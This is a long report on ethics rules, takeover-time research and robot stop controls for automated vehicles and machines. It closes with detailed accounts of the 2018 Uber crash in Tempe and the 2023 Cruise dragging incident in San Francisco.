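Germany's transport minister had already asked a commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers, car executives and others to settle such questions. The Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) contains 20 rules. Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property, as nearly everyone in the surveys would. Rule 9 prohibits "any distinction based on personal features", such as age, gender and physical or mental constitution, in an unavoidable accident. This rules out the preference for sparing the young that Moral Machine respondents showed.

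The Commission was less clear about whether the number of people harmed should matter. Rule 9 forbids designers to "offset victims against one another", but adds that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". The two statements are compatible if designers may adopt a policy that lowers everyone's risk in advance but may not select a particular person to die for others. The rule also forbids people who create a traffic risk to sacrifice those who are not involved, so a car should not mount the pavement and kill a bystander to save its passengers.

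In 2021 Germany put a shorter version into its road traffic act. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), the justice ministry's text of the act, requires a driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions (translated here):

- It is designed to avoid and reduce harm.
- If it must harm one legally protected interest or another, it considers their importance, and human life has "the highest priority".
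- If it must endanger one human life or another, it provides for "no further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics".

In its explanation of the bill, published by the Bundestag, the German parliament, the government bases this on the constitutional guarantees of human dignity and the right to life. The government argues that a list of individual dilemmas would always have gaps, so the law should only set limits for programmers. The act leaves out the Commission's statements about offsetting victims and reducing injuries, so it has no rule on whether a car may hit one person to avoid hitting three.

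To comply, an engineer needs software that can distinguish people from animals and objects, and it would be wise to treat anything doubtful as a person. The software that chooses between paths must give every person's life the same weight. Excluding personal features altogether takes more care, because a car should recognise children, who may run into the road. The clause does not stop the car from slowing down near them, since it applies only once the car cannot avoid endangering somebody. The engineer can therefore use the label "child" to predict movement and set the speed, but not to decide whom to hit.

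An injury model could break the rule even without using age as an input. If it predicts that a frail pedestrian would suffer more than a sturdier one from the same impact, a planner that minimises harm will steer towards the sturdier one, choosing between them by physical constitution. Using the same injury estimate for all pedestrians avoids this but makes the estimate less accurate. Geisslinger's planner comes close to this approach by leaving out age and gender.

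An inspector could check for bias based on personal features by running the same simulated crash twice, once with a child and once with an adult who moves in exactly the same way. If the car takes a different path, a personal feature has affected its choice. This test matters most for driving systems built as one large neural network, because such a network may have learned a preference from its training data without anyone specifying it.

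### Whether crash dilemmas are the wrong test

These surveys derive from the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. Critics of the comparison include the philosophers Himmelreich, Nyholm and Smids. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) summarises their argument that cars will rarely, if ever, face a stark choice between lives, but constantly face smaller conflicts, such as how far to slow down at a crossing with a poor view.

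Small risks add up across a fleet. If its vehicles pass cyclists ten million times a year, a wider gap that cuts the chance of injury per pass from two in a million to one in a million would prevent about ten injuries a year, while a rule for choosing between victims might not apply at all that year.

The dilemmas also leave out uncertainty. Suppose a car can stay on course, with a 10% chance of killing each of five pedestrians, or swerve into a wall, with a 60% chance of killing its passenger. Staying on course causes 0.5 expected deaths and swerving causes 0.6, so a car that minimises expected deaths should stay on course. The surveys told people that either one passenger or several pedestrians would die, so the answers cannot show whether people would accept that choice. Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledge that they left out uncertainty, and the Ethics Commission observed that cars did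 not yet have the information that textbook cases assume.

Awad and colleagues reply that people need to agree on a rule in advance, however rare the cases are, and that a car that only distributes risk still has to weigh one person's safety against another's. On this view, a dilemma works like a laboratory experiment: it isolates the conflict between values. Someone who thinks a car should ignore age when a death is certain has no obvious reason to want it to consider age when the risk is one in a million.

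That is a good defence of using dilemmas to find out which factors people consider relevant. It is a much weaker defence of using them to decide how much weight each factor gets, because people may not trade a small risk against a delay in the same way as they trade one life against another. The pictures also start too late, since most of what a designer can do for the pedestrians happens earlier, when the car sets its speed. Accordingly, the Commission's fifth rule is that designers should prevent dilemmas from arising.

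### Eighteen experts and a slow cyclist

Suryana and colleagues studied one of these everyday conflicts by interviewing 18 specialists in automated vehicles, 12 from universities and six from industry. Like the simulation by Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, their video showed a car stuck behind a slow cyclist because double lines barred it from overtaking. The opposite lane was empty, and the passenger had to get to an important meeting.

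Several experts said that the car should cross the lines to overtake the cyclist. They argued that following for a long time would hold up traffic, unsettle the cyclist and perhaps tempt other drivers into doing something dangerous. Only one, the sole expert in the legal side of automated driving, said that the car should stay behind. Across the interviews, the experts treated safety as essential and obedience to traffic rules as conditional. But they cited safety in support of both answers, since overtaking and a queue of impatient drivers are both risky.

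The researchers asked what the road users *would* do, and some experts volunteered what the car *should* do, so the result was not a vote of 17 to one. Five expected a human driver to take over and overtake, which is impossible in an empty robotaxi. Another believed that British law allowed the manoeuvre because the cyclist was slow enough. The paper also lists one expert's reasons for overtaking, then describes the same person as a believer in strict rule-following. Nobody took part as a cyclist. The interviews are more useful as a collection of reasons, which the researchers sort into 13 kinds, than as a measure of how many experts hold each view.

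Under German law, a driverless car that could continue only by breaking a traffic rule must stop safely and ask its technical supervisor to approve a manoeuvre. The Bundestag document gives the example of driving around a crashed vehicle in the opposite lane. A slow cyclist probably doesn't trigger this procedure, because the car can lawfully continue at the cyclist's speed. The designer still has to decide how far behind the cyclist the car should stay and whether it should pull over to let the traffic behind it pass.

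### From a preference to a requirement

Even a perfect survey would not establish that designers ought to do what most people want. That would also require the majority to be entitled to decide the matter, and on some questions it is not. Bigman and Gray ask what would follow if a forced choice between black and white victims revealed a racial bias. Hardly anyone would accept that as a reason to build the bias into cars. An old person's claim to equal protection likewise does not depend on what most respondents prefer.

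People's preferences also conflict. Bonnefon's participants wanted other people's cars to minimise deaths and their own to protect them, and a designer cannot satisfy both wishes with one rule for every car. Somebody has to decide which wish deserves more weight, and neither survey counts nor sales figures can settle that. People now pay to ride in driverless taxis, but their choices reflect the price and the waiting time more than a crash rule they have probably never seen.

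Awad and colleagues warn that a government that refuses to give children special status will have to explain why, and will face a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child. They do not claim that policymakers should simply follow public opinion. The prospect of a backlash is a good reason to explain the rule before such a crash happens, but not to change it.

Preferences deserve more weight when every option is lawful and acceptably safe and the people answering are the ones affected. For example, a company deciding how long its cars may follow a cyclist should ask cyclists, who know better than engineers how long they can tolerate having a car behind them.

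## Laboratory experiments on whether people can take back control

Many override requirements assume that a person will notice a problem, understand it and act in time. British law on self-driving cars and European law on machinery both rely on this without specifying how many seconds people need. Experimenters can measure this by staging an emergency and timing the response. A survey could not, because few people can predict how fast they would react to an emergency they have never faced.

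### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the best-known reasons to doubt that people can take back control when needed. Writing mainly about industrial plants, she observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they don't know how to automate. The operator then has to handle rare, difficult cases without the practice that easy ones used to provide. Someone who has watched a plant run itself for months may overcorrect after taking over, making the process swing back and forth. People usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal operation does.

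The operator also lacks a sense of what has just been happening. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get this sense. Watching the machine continuously does not solve the problem, because even a highly motivated person can usefully watch a display for only about half an hour when little happens on it. Making operators keep a log does not help much either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

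A good automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it. A car might steer against the pull of a slowly deflating tyre for ten minutes, then return control to the driver only when it can no longer compensate. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to monitor unusual changes and to fail obviously.

Her paper argues from earlier research that people will struggle to take over, but it does not predict how many seconds late they will be.

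### How a takeover experiment works

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a typical experiment, conducted in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. Each participant rode in an automated car while doing a memory task that required comparing each item in a sequence with an earlier one. After 30 to 60 seconds, when the car was 7 seconds away from a crash scene, it issued a takeover request. Participants had been told to drop the task and start driving immediately. Each person did this nine times, with three levels of traffic and three versions of the task.

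Other experiments vary how long the warning lasts. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) tested warnings of 4, 8 or 12 seconds, with a countdown on the display, on 42 people, five of whom were later excluded. Participants took control by pressing a red button on the steering wheel. In *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026), the warning lasted between 4 and 10 seconds, and pressing the brake pedal gave the driver full control at once, including the steering.

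### The average driver and the slow one

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 such studies, with 4,556 participants in total. They defined takeover time as the time from the request, or from the hazard if there was no request, until the driver first braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies reported 520 average times for different conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

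Comparisons within the same study give the best evidence of what makes people slower or faster:

| Comparison | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long warning instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no task | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic instead of an empty road | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
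| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The results for closed eyes, traffic and signal type each come from five or fewer studies. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, perhaps because older drivers compensate by being more cautious.

People who have more warning use some of the time to check their mirrors or adjust their seat, so the first row is not an argument for short warnings. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review in which drivers with 3 seconds of warning took 1.14 seconds on average to respond, and drivers with 7 seconds took 3.04. The second group still had about 4 seconds left, compared with about 2 for the first.

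An average also doesn't show how slow the slowest drivers are, and they are the most likely to crash. Suppose drivers take 2.7 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.3 seconds. If the times follow a log-normal distribution, which has the long tail of slow responses typical of reaction times, about 1 driver in 100 needs more than 7 seconds and 1 in 1,000 needs more than 10. A fleet that issued 10,000 takeover requests a day would have about ten drivers a day who had not touched the controls after 10 seconds. The true number could be higher, because the published averages leave out participants who never responded. Zhang and colleagues therefore decline to recommend any warning time as safe in general.

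### Touching the wheel and understanding the road

A driver can grab the wheel before knowing why the car issued a takeover request. Someone looking up from a film has to find the hazard, check whether the next lane is free and judge the speed of the cars in it. Takeover time ends when the driver first presses a pedal or turns the wheel, so it may include all of this work or hardly any of it. Zhang and colleagues note that in several experiments with short warnings or heavy mental workload, drivers responded quickly but dangerously, for example by braking or steering violently.

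A button press is an especially weak sign of understanding, since a participant can press a button without looking at the road. Experimenters learn more by recording how close the car comes to other vehicles and how sharply the driver brakes or steers. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), the Delft researchers also asked drivers to rate their own takeovers. Those ratings can reveal stress that the car's path does not show, but a driver who never saw a motorcycle in the next lane may rate the takeover highly. Pausing the simulator and asking the driver where the other vehicles are would test understanding more directly.

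### Ten seconds at 130 km/h

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies to systems that keep a car in its lane on roads without pedestrians or cyclists, where a barrier separates the two directions of traffic. The original version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and the amended one allows up to 130 km/h. When the system issues a transition demand, which tells the driver to take back control, it must make the warning more intense within 4 seconds, and by then the warning must include something the driver can feel, such as vibration. If the driver does not respond, the car keeps driving for at least 10 seconds after the demand began, and then must begin a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stop.

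At 130 km/h a car covers about 361 metres in 10 seconds. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, normally the most the Regulation allows for this manoeuvre, it needs another 163 metres to stop. For an event that can be predicted, such as a motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. At 130 km/h that means more than half a kilometre before the exit.

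Ten seconds is several times the average takeover time, and one of the reviews that Zhang and colleagues cite considered it adequate, with the caveat that the driver's condition matters. It is reasonable for a driver who is awake and has a clear road ahead, but it does not guarantee 10 seconds before a hazard. When an unexpected hazard appears, the system must issue the takeover demand as soon as it detects the hazard, however close. After a severe failure, the car may start its minimum risk manoeuvre immediately.

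Suppose the car is travelling at 130 km/h when it detects a stationary lorry 150 metres ahead. The mean takeover time in urgent situations across the studies was 2.25 seconds, during which the car would travel 81 metres. If the driver then braked at 6 metres per second squared, the car would hit the lorry at almost 80 km/h. If the car itself braked equally hard as soon as it detected the lorry, it would stop after 109 metres. The United Nations therefore requires the system to carry out an emergency manoeuvre itself when a collision is imminent.

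The Regulation also requires the car to monitor whether the driver is available, using at least two signs, such as blinking and head movement, from the past 30 seconds. If the signs stop, the car must warn the driver, and after 15 seconds of warning it must issue a transition demand. Someone who falls asleep just after passing the check could therefore sleep for 55 seconds, or about 2 kilometres at top speed, before the car has to determine whether to stop.

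Another weakness is that the car must switch off films and games on its own displays when it demands a takeover, but it cannot switch off a phone in the driver's hand. Handheld devices caused one of the largest delays in the experiments, and Zhang and colleagues recommend forbidding them wherever a takeover could be urgent. A car could enforce this with the camera it already uses to watch the driver.

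### Why short sessions flatter the driver

Zhang and colleagues found a mean takeover time of 2.14 seconds at Level 2, where the driver must still watch the road, and 2.80 seconds at higher levels. When they controlled for the other conditions in a statistical model, Level 2 drivers were still about half a second faster, at 1.62 seconds against 2.15.

These results do not show that people are good at supervising a car. The studies often did not report how drowsy the drivers were or how long the automation had been on, so the meta-analysis could not test Bainbridge's half-hour limit. A participant who gets a takeover request after 45 seconds has had no time to become bored, and one who has already had eight requests expects another. The safety operator in the Tempe crash, by contrast, had the job of watching a car that usually needed no help. At Level 2 the driver must also catch, without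 any alert, errors that the car has not noticed.

Drivers in experiments react faster than drivers on ordinary roads because they expect to have to take over, though the lack of real danger may slow them down. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car on a road or track. Zhang and colleagues think simulators are more reliable for the direction of an effect than for its size in seconds. A designer can be fairly confident that using a phone delays the driver, but much less confident that the delay is 1.33 seconds.

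People may also quickly become less wary of a machine. In Haney, Ammons and Choi's *Effects of robot arm design and movement speed during human-robot interaction*, 56 adults sorted objects beside a virtual robot arm. Over 27 trials, their ratings of fear and surprise fell and their trust rose. This may be a sensible response, since the robot never hit anyone, but it also means that a worker's alertness on the first morning is poor evidence of their alertness a month later. Virtual reality can also distort behaviour. In *A Comparison of the Psychological Effects of Robot Motion*, a moving robot raised anxiety similarly in real and virtual settings, but people worked faster overall in the virtual ones.

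### Driving from a distance

*A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) reports tests in which people used a steering wheel and pedals to control a vehicle over a 4G mobile network. Commands took about 100 milliseconds to reach the vehicle, and information took about 300 milliseconds to come back. With the same delays, a car moving at 50 km/h would travel about 5.6 metres between recording an image and receiving a command based on it, even if the operator reacted instantly.

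*Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) describes how network delay affected a simulated car that used camera images to stay in its lane. Performance did not decline in proportion to the delay. Because software steered the car, the result shows that delay can be a problem even without driver fatigue, but it does not show how a person would cope.

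People can compensate for a communication delay by anticipating and slowing down. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), participants practised driving a mobile robot without any delay, then drove it along a route under delays from 0 to 500 milliseconds, in steps of 100. People can learn to adjust to a fixed delay, but mobile networks also lose data and change speed without warning, which makes the timing harder to predict.

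In all three tests, the operator had only one vehicle. A person who supervises several also has to find out which one needs help and where it is. Suppose a supervisor has 20 vehicles, each of which needs help for three minutes once every two hours. The supervisor is busy half the time, so roughly half the requests arrive while they are dealing with another vehicle. Each vehicle must therefore be able to wait safely for several minutes, even if the video link is fast.

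### Stopping a robot nearby

A person standing beside a robot has no video delay and need only press a button to stop it. Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, asked nine men to stop an industrial arm when it moved past its usual turning point. When the arm moved at 15 centimetres per second, the men took about 0.40 seconds to react and the arm overshot by 6 centimetres. At 45 centimetres per second, they took only about 0.25 seconds, probably because the faster movement was easier to notice, but the arm overshot by 10.9 centimetres.

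These men knew what to look for and had practised. Helander and colleagues also describe a Japanese experiment in which participants pressed a button to make a robot rise, but it came towards them instead. They took 0.53 seconds on average to stop it, and someone two standard deviations slower than average would take 1.42 seconds. An arm moving at 25 centimetres per second, the limit in American and international standards at the time, would travel about 36 centimetres in that time. A worker programming a robot might have their face only 20 to 30 centimetres from it.

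Slowing a robot down helps much more than improving its stop button. Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, had 12 men make 60 emergency stops each, using buttons in ten positions on a handheld controller. They reached a large button on the front in as little as 0.110 seconds, and a small one on the left side in 0.169. The difference of 0.06 seconds is useful, but a robot moving at 25 centimetres per second travels only 1.5 centimetres in that time. Collins started the timer when the hand began to move, so his results exclude the time people need to notice the danger and decide to act, which is longer when they are surprised.

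People may hesitate for social reasons too. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes workshops in which dancers moved with robot arms while other people held stop buttons. One of these people stopped an arm as it neared a dancer's thigh, and said afterwards: "I was thinking, my God, I haven't pressed it properly". She had also worried about interrupting the dancer's enjoyment. This is one person's account, but Helander and colleagues predicted that pressure to keep a factory line moving could similarly make workers wait for stronger evidence of danger. Managers can reduce this hesitation by never penalising a stop that turns out to be unnecessary.

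The way a robot shuts down might add to people's reluctance to switch it off. In *It was Tragic* (2025), people sat with a robot arm that seemed to take an interest in their work, and after about two minutes a researcher asked them to switch it off. For some participants, the arm then performed a movement designed for the shutdown. The researchers studied people's impressions of the robot, not how fast they would stop it in an emergency. Designers should nevertheless leave expressive gestures out of an emergency stop, because they don't improve safety and could make the next user reluctant to stop the robot.

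In *CALM*, Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026) measured when people want a humanoid robot to stop, which is different from when they need it to stop. A robot 1.18 metres tall walked towards 41 seated people at 0.4 metres per second, and participants clicked a mouse when it reached their comfort limit. With its arms down, the robot stopped 62 to 66 centimetres away on average, measured from its position to the centre of the chair. With its arms stretched forward, it stopped 31 to 36 centimetres further back. Room size had no detectable effect on the distance.

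People did not fully compensate for the robot's outstretched hands, which reached 45 centimetres in front of its chest. The nearest part of the robot ended up 9 to 14 centimetres closer to the person than when its arms were down. A comfortable distance also leaves little room to react in an emergency. If the robot suddenly started walking again and the person took 1.42 seconds to react, it would cover 57 centimetres before they clicked. A designer can use these results to decide when a robot should fold its arms, but should calculate the safety distance separately.

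### When the override causes the harm

An emergency stop on an ordinary machine should work with a single push, because an accidental stop usually does little harm. Accidentally switching off an automated driving system, however, could leave a car with no driver. The United Nations therefore requires a safeguard, such as a double press, against switching the system off unintentionally, and the car must also ensure that the driver controls the steering.

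The same concern applies to the pedals. If braking always returned full control to the driver, as it did in the 2026 takeover experiment, someone who braked with a phone in both hands would leave nobody steering. Under UN Regulation 157, braking or accelerating switches the system off only if the driver is holding the wheel. Pressing the accelerator hard enough also triggers a transition demand, so a driver like McGee, whose foot on the accelerator overrode his Tesla's cruise control, would at least be warned that he needed to take over.

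The Regulation also lets a car weaken or ignore a driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. If a startled driver swerves towards a passing motorcycle, blocking the swerve could save the motorcyclist's life. But if the car's sensors have missed a fallen ladder ahead and registered a shadow in the next lane as a vehicle, blocking the same movement would cause a crash. Designers should reserve this power for cases where the evidence of a collision is strong, and the car should record each use so that investigators can tell when it overrode the driver.

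### What a workable override needs

A warning should give slow, distracted drivers enough time to understand the situation and complete a manoeuvre. If 99% of drivers understand a particular situation within 9 seconds, and changing lanes takes another 4, the warning has to come at least 13 seconds before the car reaches the obstacle. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 470 metres in that time. If the sensors cannot detect an obstacle that far away, the company can lower the car's speed or have the car make the manoeuvre itself, but it should not rely on drivers to react faster. It also needs a plan for the 1% of drivers who take longer than 9 seconds to understand the situation.

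A takeover request should use sound or vibration, since the driver may not be looking at the display. It should also convey what the problem is, where it is and what the car is doing about it. Zhang and colleagues found that signals indicating the direction of a hazard did not shorten takeover time, but noted that they might still improve manoeuvres. A remote operator also needs to know how old the video is.

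Different people should have different powers to intervene. Anyone near a slow warehouse vehicle should be able to stop it, but only someone who is in the driver's seat, holding the wheel and watching the road should be able to take over a car at speed. Anyone who may have to take over also needs practice. Drivers were one second faster the second time they took over, which suggests that a supervised rehearsal before the first real trip would help, although the experiments did not test whether the benefit lasts for months. Bainbridge pointed out that the most reliable automatic systems may need the most training, because their operators get so little practice at work.

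Training cannot make up for a design that gives people too little time to respond. Bainbridge thought a person could reasonably take charge of a shutdown if the process could run safely for several minutes while they worked out what was happening. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she advised against building the machine.

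## Two accident investigations: Tempe in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023

Uber tested self-driving cars in Arizona without the kind of automatic response that Bainbridge wanted, and relied on the person in the driver's seat to intervene when the software could not prevent a crash. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Five years later in San Francisco, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors, dragged a woman about 20 feet (6 metres) along the street and severely injured her.

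### Six seconds in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign blame, reconstructed the Tempe crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) in the right-hand lane. Herzberg was crossing from the left, away from any crosswalk.

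| Seconds before impact | Software's classification and prediction | Car and operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Not yet detected | Operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Car keeps its speed |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, standing still | |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating; standing still or driving along the next lane | |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle, standing still, then riding along the next lane | |
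| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Software holds back emergency braking for a second |
| 1 | | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Alarm sounds; car plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | Operator turns the wheel |
| 0 | | Car hits Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

Whenever the software reclassified an object, it predicted the object's path without using its earlier positions. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the software kept treating her as a new object that was either standing still or moving along its lane. It also was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber knew that people did this and trained its operators to watch for them, and operators told the NTSB that they saw them routinely.

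The software must therefore keep its record of an object's measured movement when the object's label changes, and the car must slow down for something heading into its path even if the software cannot identify it.

Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. This was a reasonable worry, since other vehicles had rear-ended its test cars in 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents recorded in autonomous mode before Herzberg's death. But the software did not alert the operator when the delay began, and if the car could no longer avoid a crash when the delay ended, it did not brake hard to reduce the impact.

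The recorded speeds suggest that removing the delay alone would have done little to prevent Herzberg's death. The car was about 22 metres away when the delay began. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared for each second, so the car would probably still have hit her at more than 30 mph (48 km/h). If braking could have built up at 20 metres per second squared for each second, the limit Uber adopted later, the speed would have been a little over 20 mph. Predicting her path correctly would have helped far more. When Uber simulated the crash with software that kept track of earlier positions and allowed for people crossing anywhere, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided her.

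### The safeguards Uber removed

The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but Uber's system switched it off because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its own system on. The car missed her in 17 of them, because slowing down gave her time to get across, and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three.

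Volvo had a stake in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got similar results on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency, worked with Volvo on which of the two systems would take priority, and left Volvo's braking on.

About five months before the crash, Uber had also removed a second person from the car, who took notes on the software's behaviour. A new tablet let the operator do both jobs. The operator on the night of the crash had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put a phone, including 23 glances in the three minutes before the crash. Uber had a camera pointing at her, but supervisors rarely reviewed such recordings.

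The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Participants in experiments took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over control, so some attentive operators might still have hit the pedestrian, but at a lower speed.

In its statement of probable cause, the Board first cited the operator's failure to watch the road. It then cited Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency, and attributed all three to an "inadequate safety culture". Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no safety plan, and its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also served as safety manager. The Board also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while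 impaired by drugs.

Uber replaced other safeguards with a person. Under European machinery rules, not even an emergency stop may replace other safeguards. A company should not switch off a safeguard until it has shown that the replacement works at least as well.

### Who answered for Herzberg's death

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another Arizona county. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), concluded in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but did not explain why. She also warned that the collision video probably did not show events accurately. Herzberg becomes visible in it only about two seconds before impact. In a police test under the same lighting, an officer driving the car could see a similarly dressed person from 637 feet (194 metres) away, although he was driving at 5 mph and knew someone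 would be there.

Prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. Her lawyers said that she had been reading work messages on a company phone while a television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Streaming records prove only that the show was playing, but whether she was watching it or reading messages, she was not watching the road. She pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the Maricopa County Superior Court placed her on supervised probation for three years from 28 July 2023 (*Sentencing Order*, 2023). Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme (Meyer, 2019).

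Vasquez is only partly an example of a moral crumple zone, because she broke a rule she knew and could have followed. But Uber had made her the last safeguard and had little idea whether she was doing the job.

### Twenty feet in San Francisco

Cruise (2024) gave California's utilities regulator a report that the law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote about a crash involving a Cruise car, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a junction against the signal when a Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the next lane. A driverless Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), 0.78 seconds after she landed. The Nissan's driver fled.

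Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that the car had several ways to avoid her, but that its software could not recognise that a vehicle in the next lane was about to hit a pedestrian.

Exponent's figures partly support this argument. The Nissan hit the woman 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, and the Cruise car needed to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before its own impact to stop in time. That left it about 2.1 seconds to react. Exponent assumed that a person would need 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, but a computer can respond much faster. Comparing the car only with a human driver can therefore excuse it for not using its faster reactions, which are one of its main advantages.

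The dragging is much harder to excuse. The car came to a stop less than two seconds after hitting the woman, then moved forward again for these reasons:

1. The software had the wrong position for her at the moment of impact, so it concluded that something had struck the side of the car.
2. After a side collision, its programmed response was to pull over to the outermost lane. A correct reading would have led to an emergency stop.
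3. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrong, so the software did not accept the position as a stopping place.
4. The car drove forward at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) with the woman underneath. A side camera showed her legs, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify or track them.

The car finally stopped because its left rear wheel had not turned in step with the others, which the software treated as a fault. The software never recognized that the car was dragging a person. According to Quinn Emanuel's report, the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said the next day that Cruise's cars could continue for up to 100 feet or a full block in search of somewhere to pull over.

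*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) points out that the car was pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition. Pulling over reduces risk only if nobody is under the car or in its way. The software chose this manoeuvre using the same mistaken information that had caused it to misread the impact. A fallback has to remain reasonably safe when perception is wrong, because a perception error may be what triggered the fallback.

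After any contact that may have involved a person, a car on a city street should stay where it is until someone has checked. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* likewise suggests waiting for remote confirmation. This rule would sometimes leave a car blocking a lane because it had hit a bin, which is a minor drawback at city speeds, but the choice is harder on a motorway.

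Remote staff had almost no chance to prevent the dragging, because only 8.8 seconds passed between the impact and the final stop. Even an assistant who understood everything at once could have helped only if the car had waited. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* says that the staff seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately, but Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation could not establish exactly what they saw. In interview notes quoted by Quinn Emanuel, one of them said that you could "see and hear the bumps", but the law firm was unable to interview that person.

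### What Cruise told the regulators

A Cruise engineer told colleagues at 3:45 a.m. that the car appeared to have moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees, including senior leaders, knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials later that day. While preparing to meet NHTSA, a company lawyer called the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly". Cruise planned to play officials a 45-second video that showed the dragging and to answer their questions. But in three of the meetings, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging.

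Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first written report, which left it out, although the rules require a description of what happens after a crash. Cruise said in its ten-day report that there was nothing to update, and included the dragging only in the 30-day report. It also kept telling journalists that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman, hours after its leaders knew this was false.

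On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. According to Cruise, one of the department's stated reasons was the company's failure to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude. That finding deserves some caution because Cruise and General Motors were the law firm's clients, and the firm did not interview the regulators and could not determine which video the department had seen. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, adds that the report omits General Motors' internal discussions.

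Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and later laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). In January 2024 the company faced a possible fine of $1.5 million over the omissions. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise had offered to pay $75,000 and that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating.

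A company can reduce the risk of such omissions by requiring someone who has seen all the data to approve every crash report. Regulators can also require companies to submit the complete recording as a file, so that what regulators learn does not depend on a video call or on asking the right question.

### Which causes a fixed machine could share

| Cause | Tempe | San Francisco | Possible in a fixed automatic machine? |
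|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Lost a walking woman's track | Misplaced a woman it had hit | Only in a simpler form |
| Fallback logic | Held back braking | Left a safe stop | Rarely |
| Human backup | Distracted operator | No time for remote staff | Yes |
| Organisation | Removed safeguards, rarely checked operators | Poor coordination after the crash | Yes |
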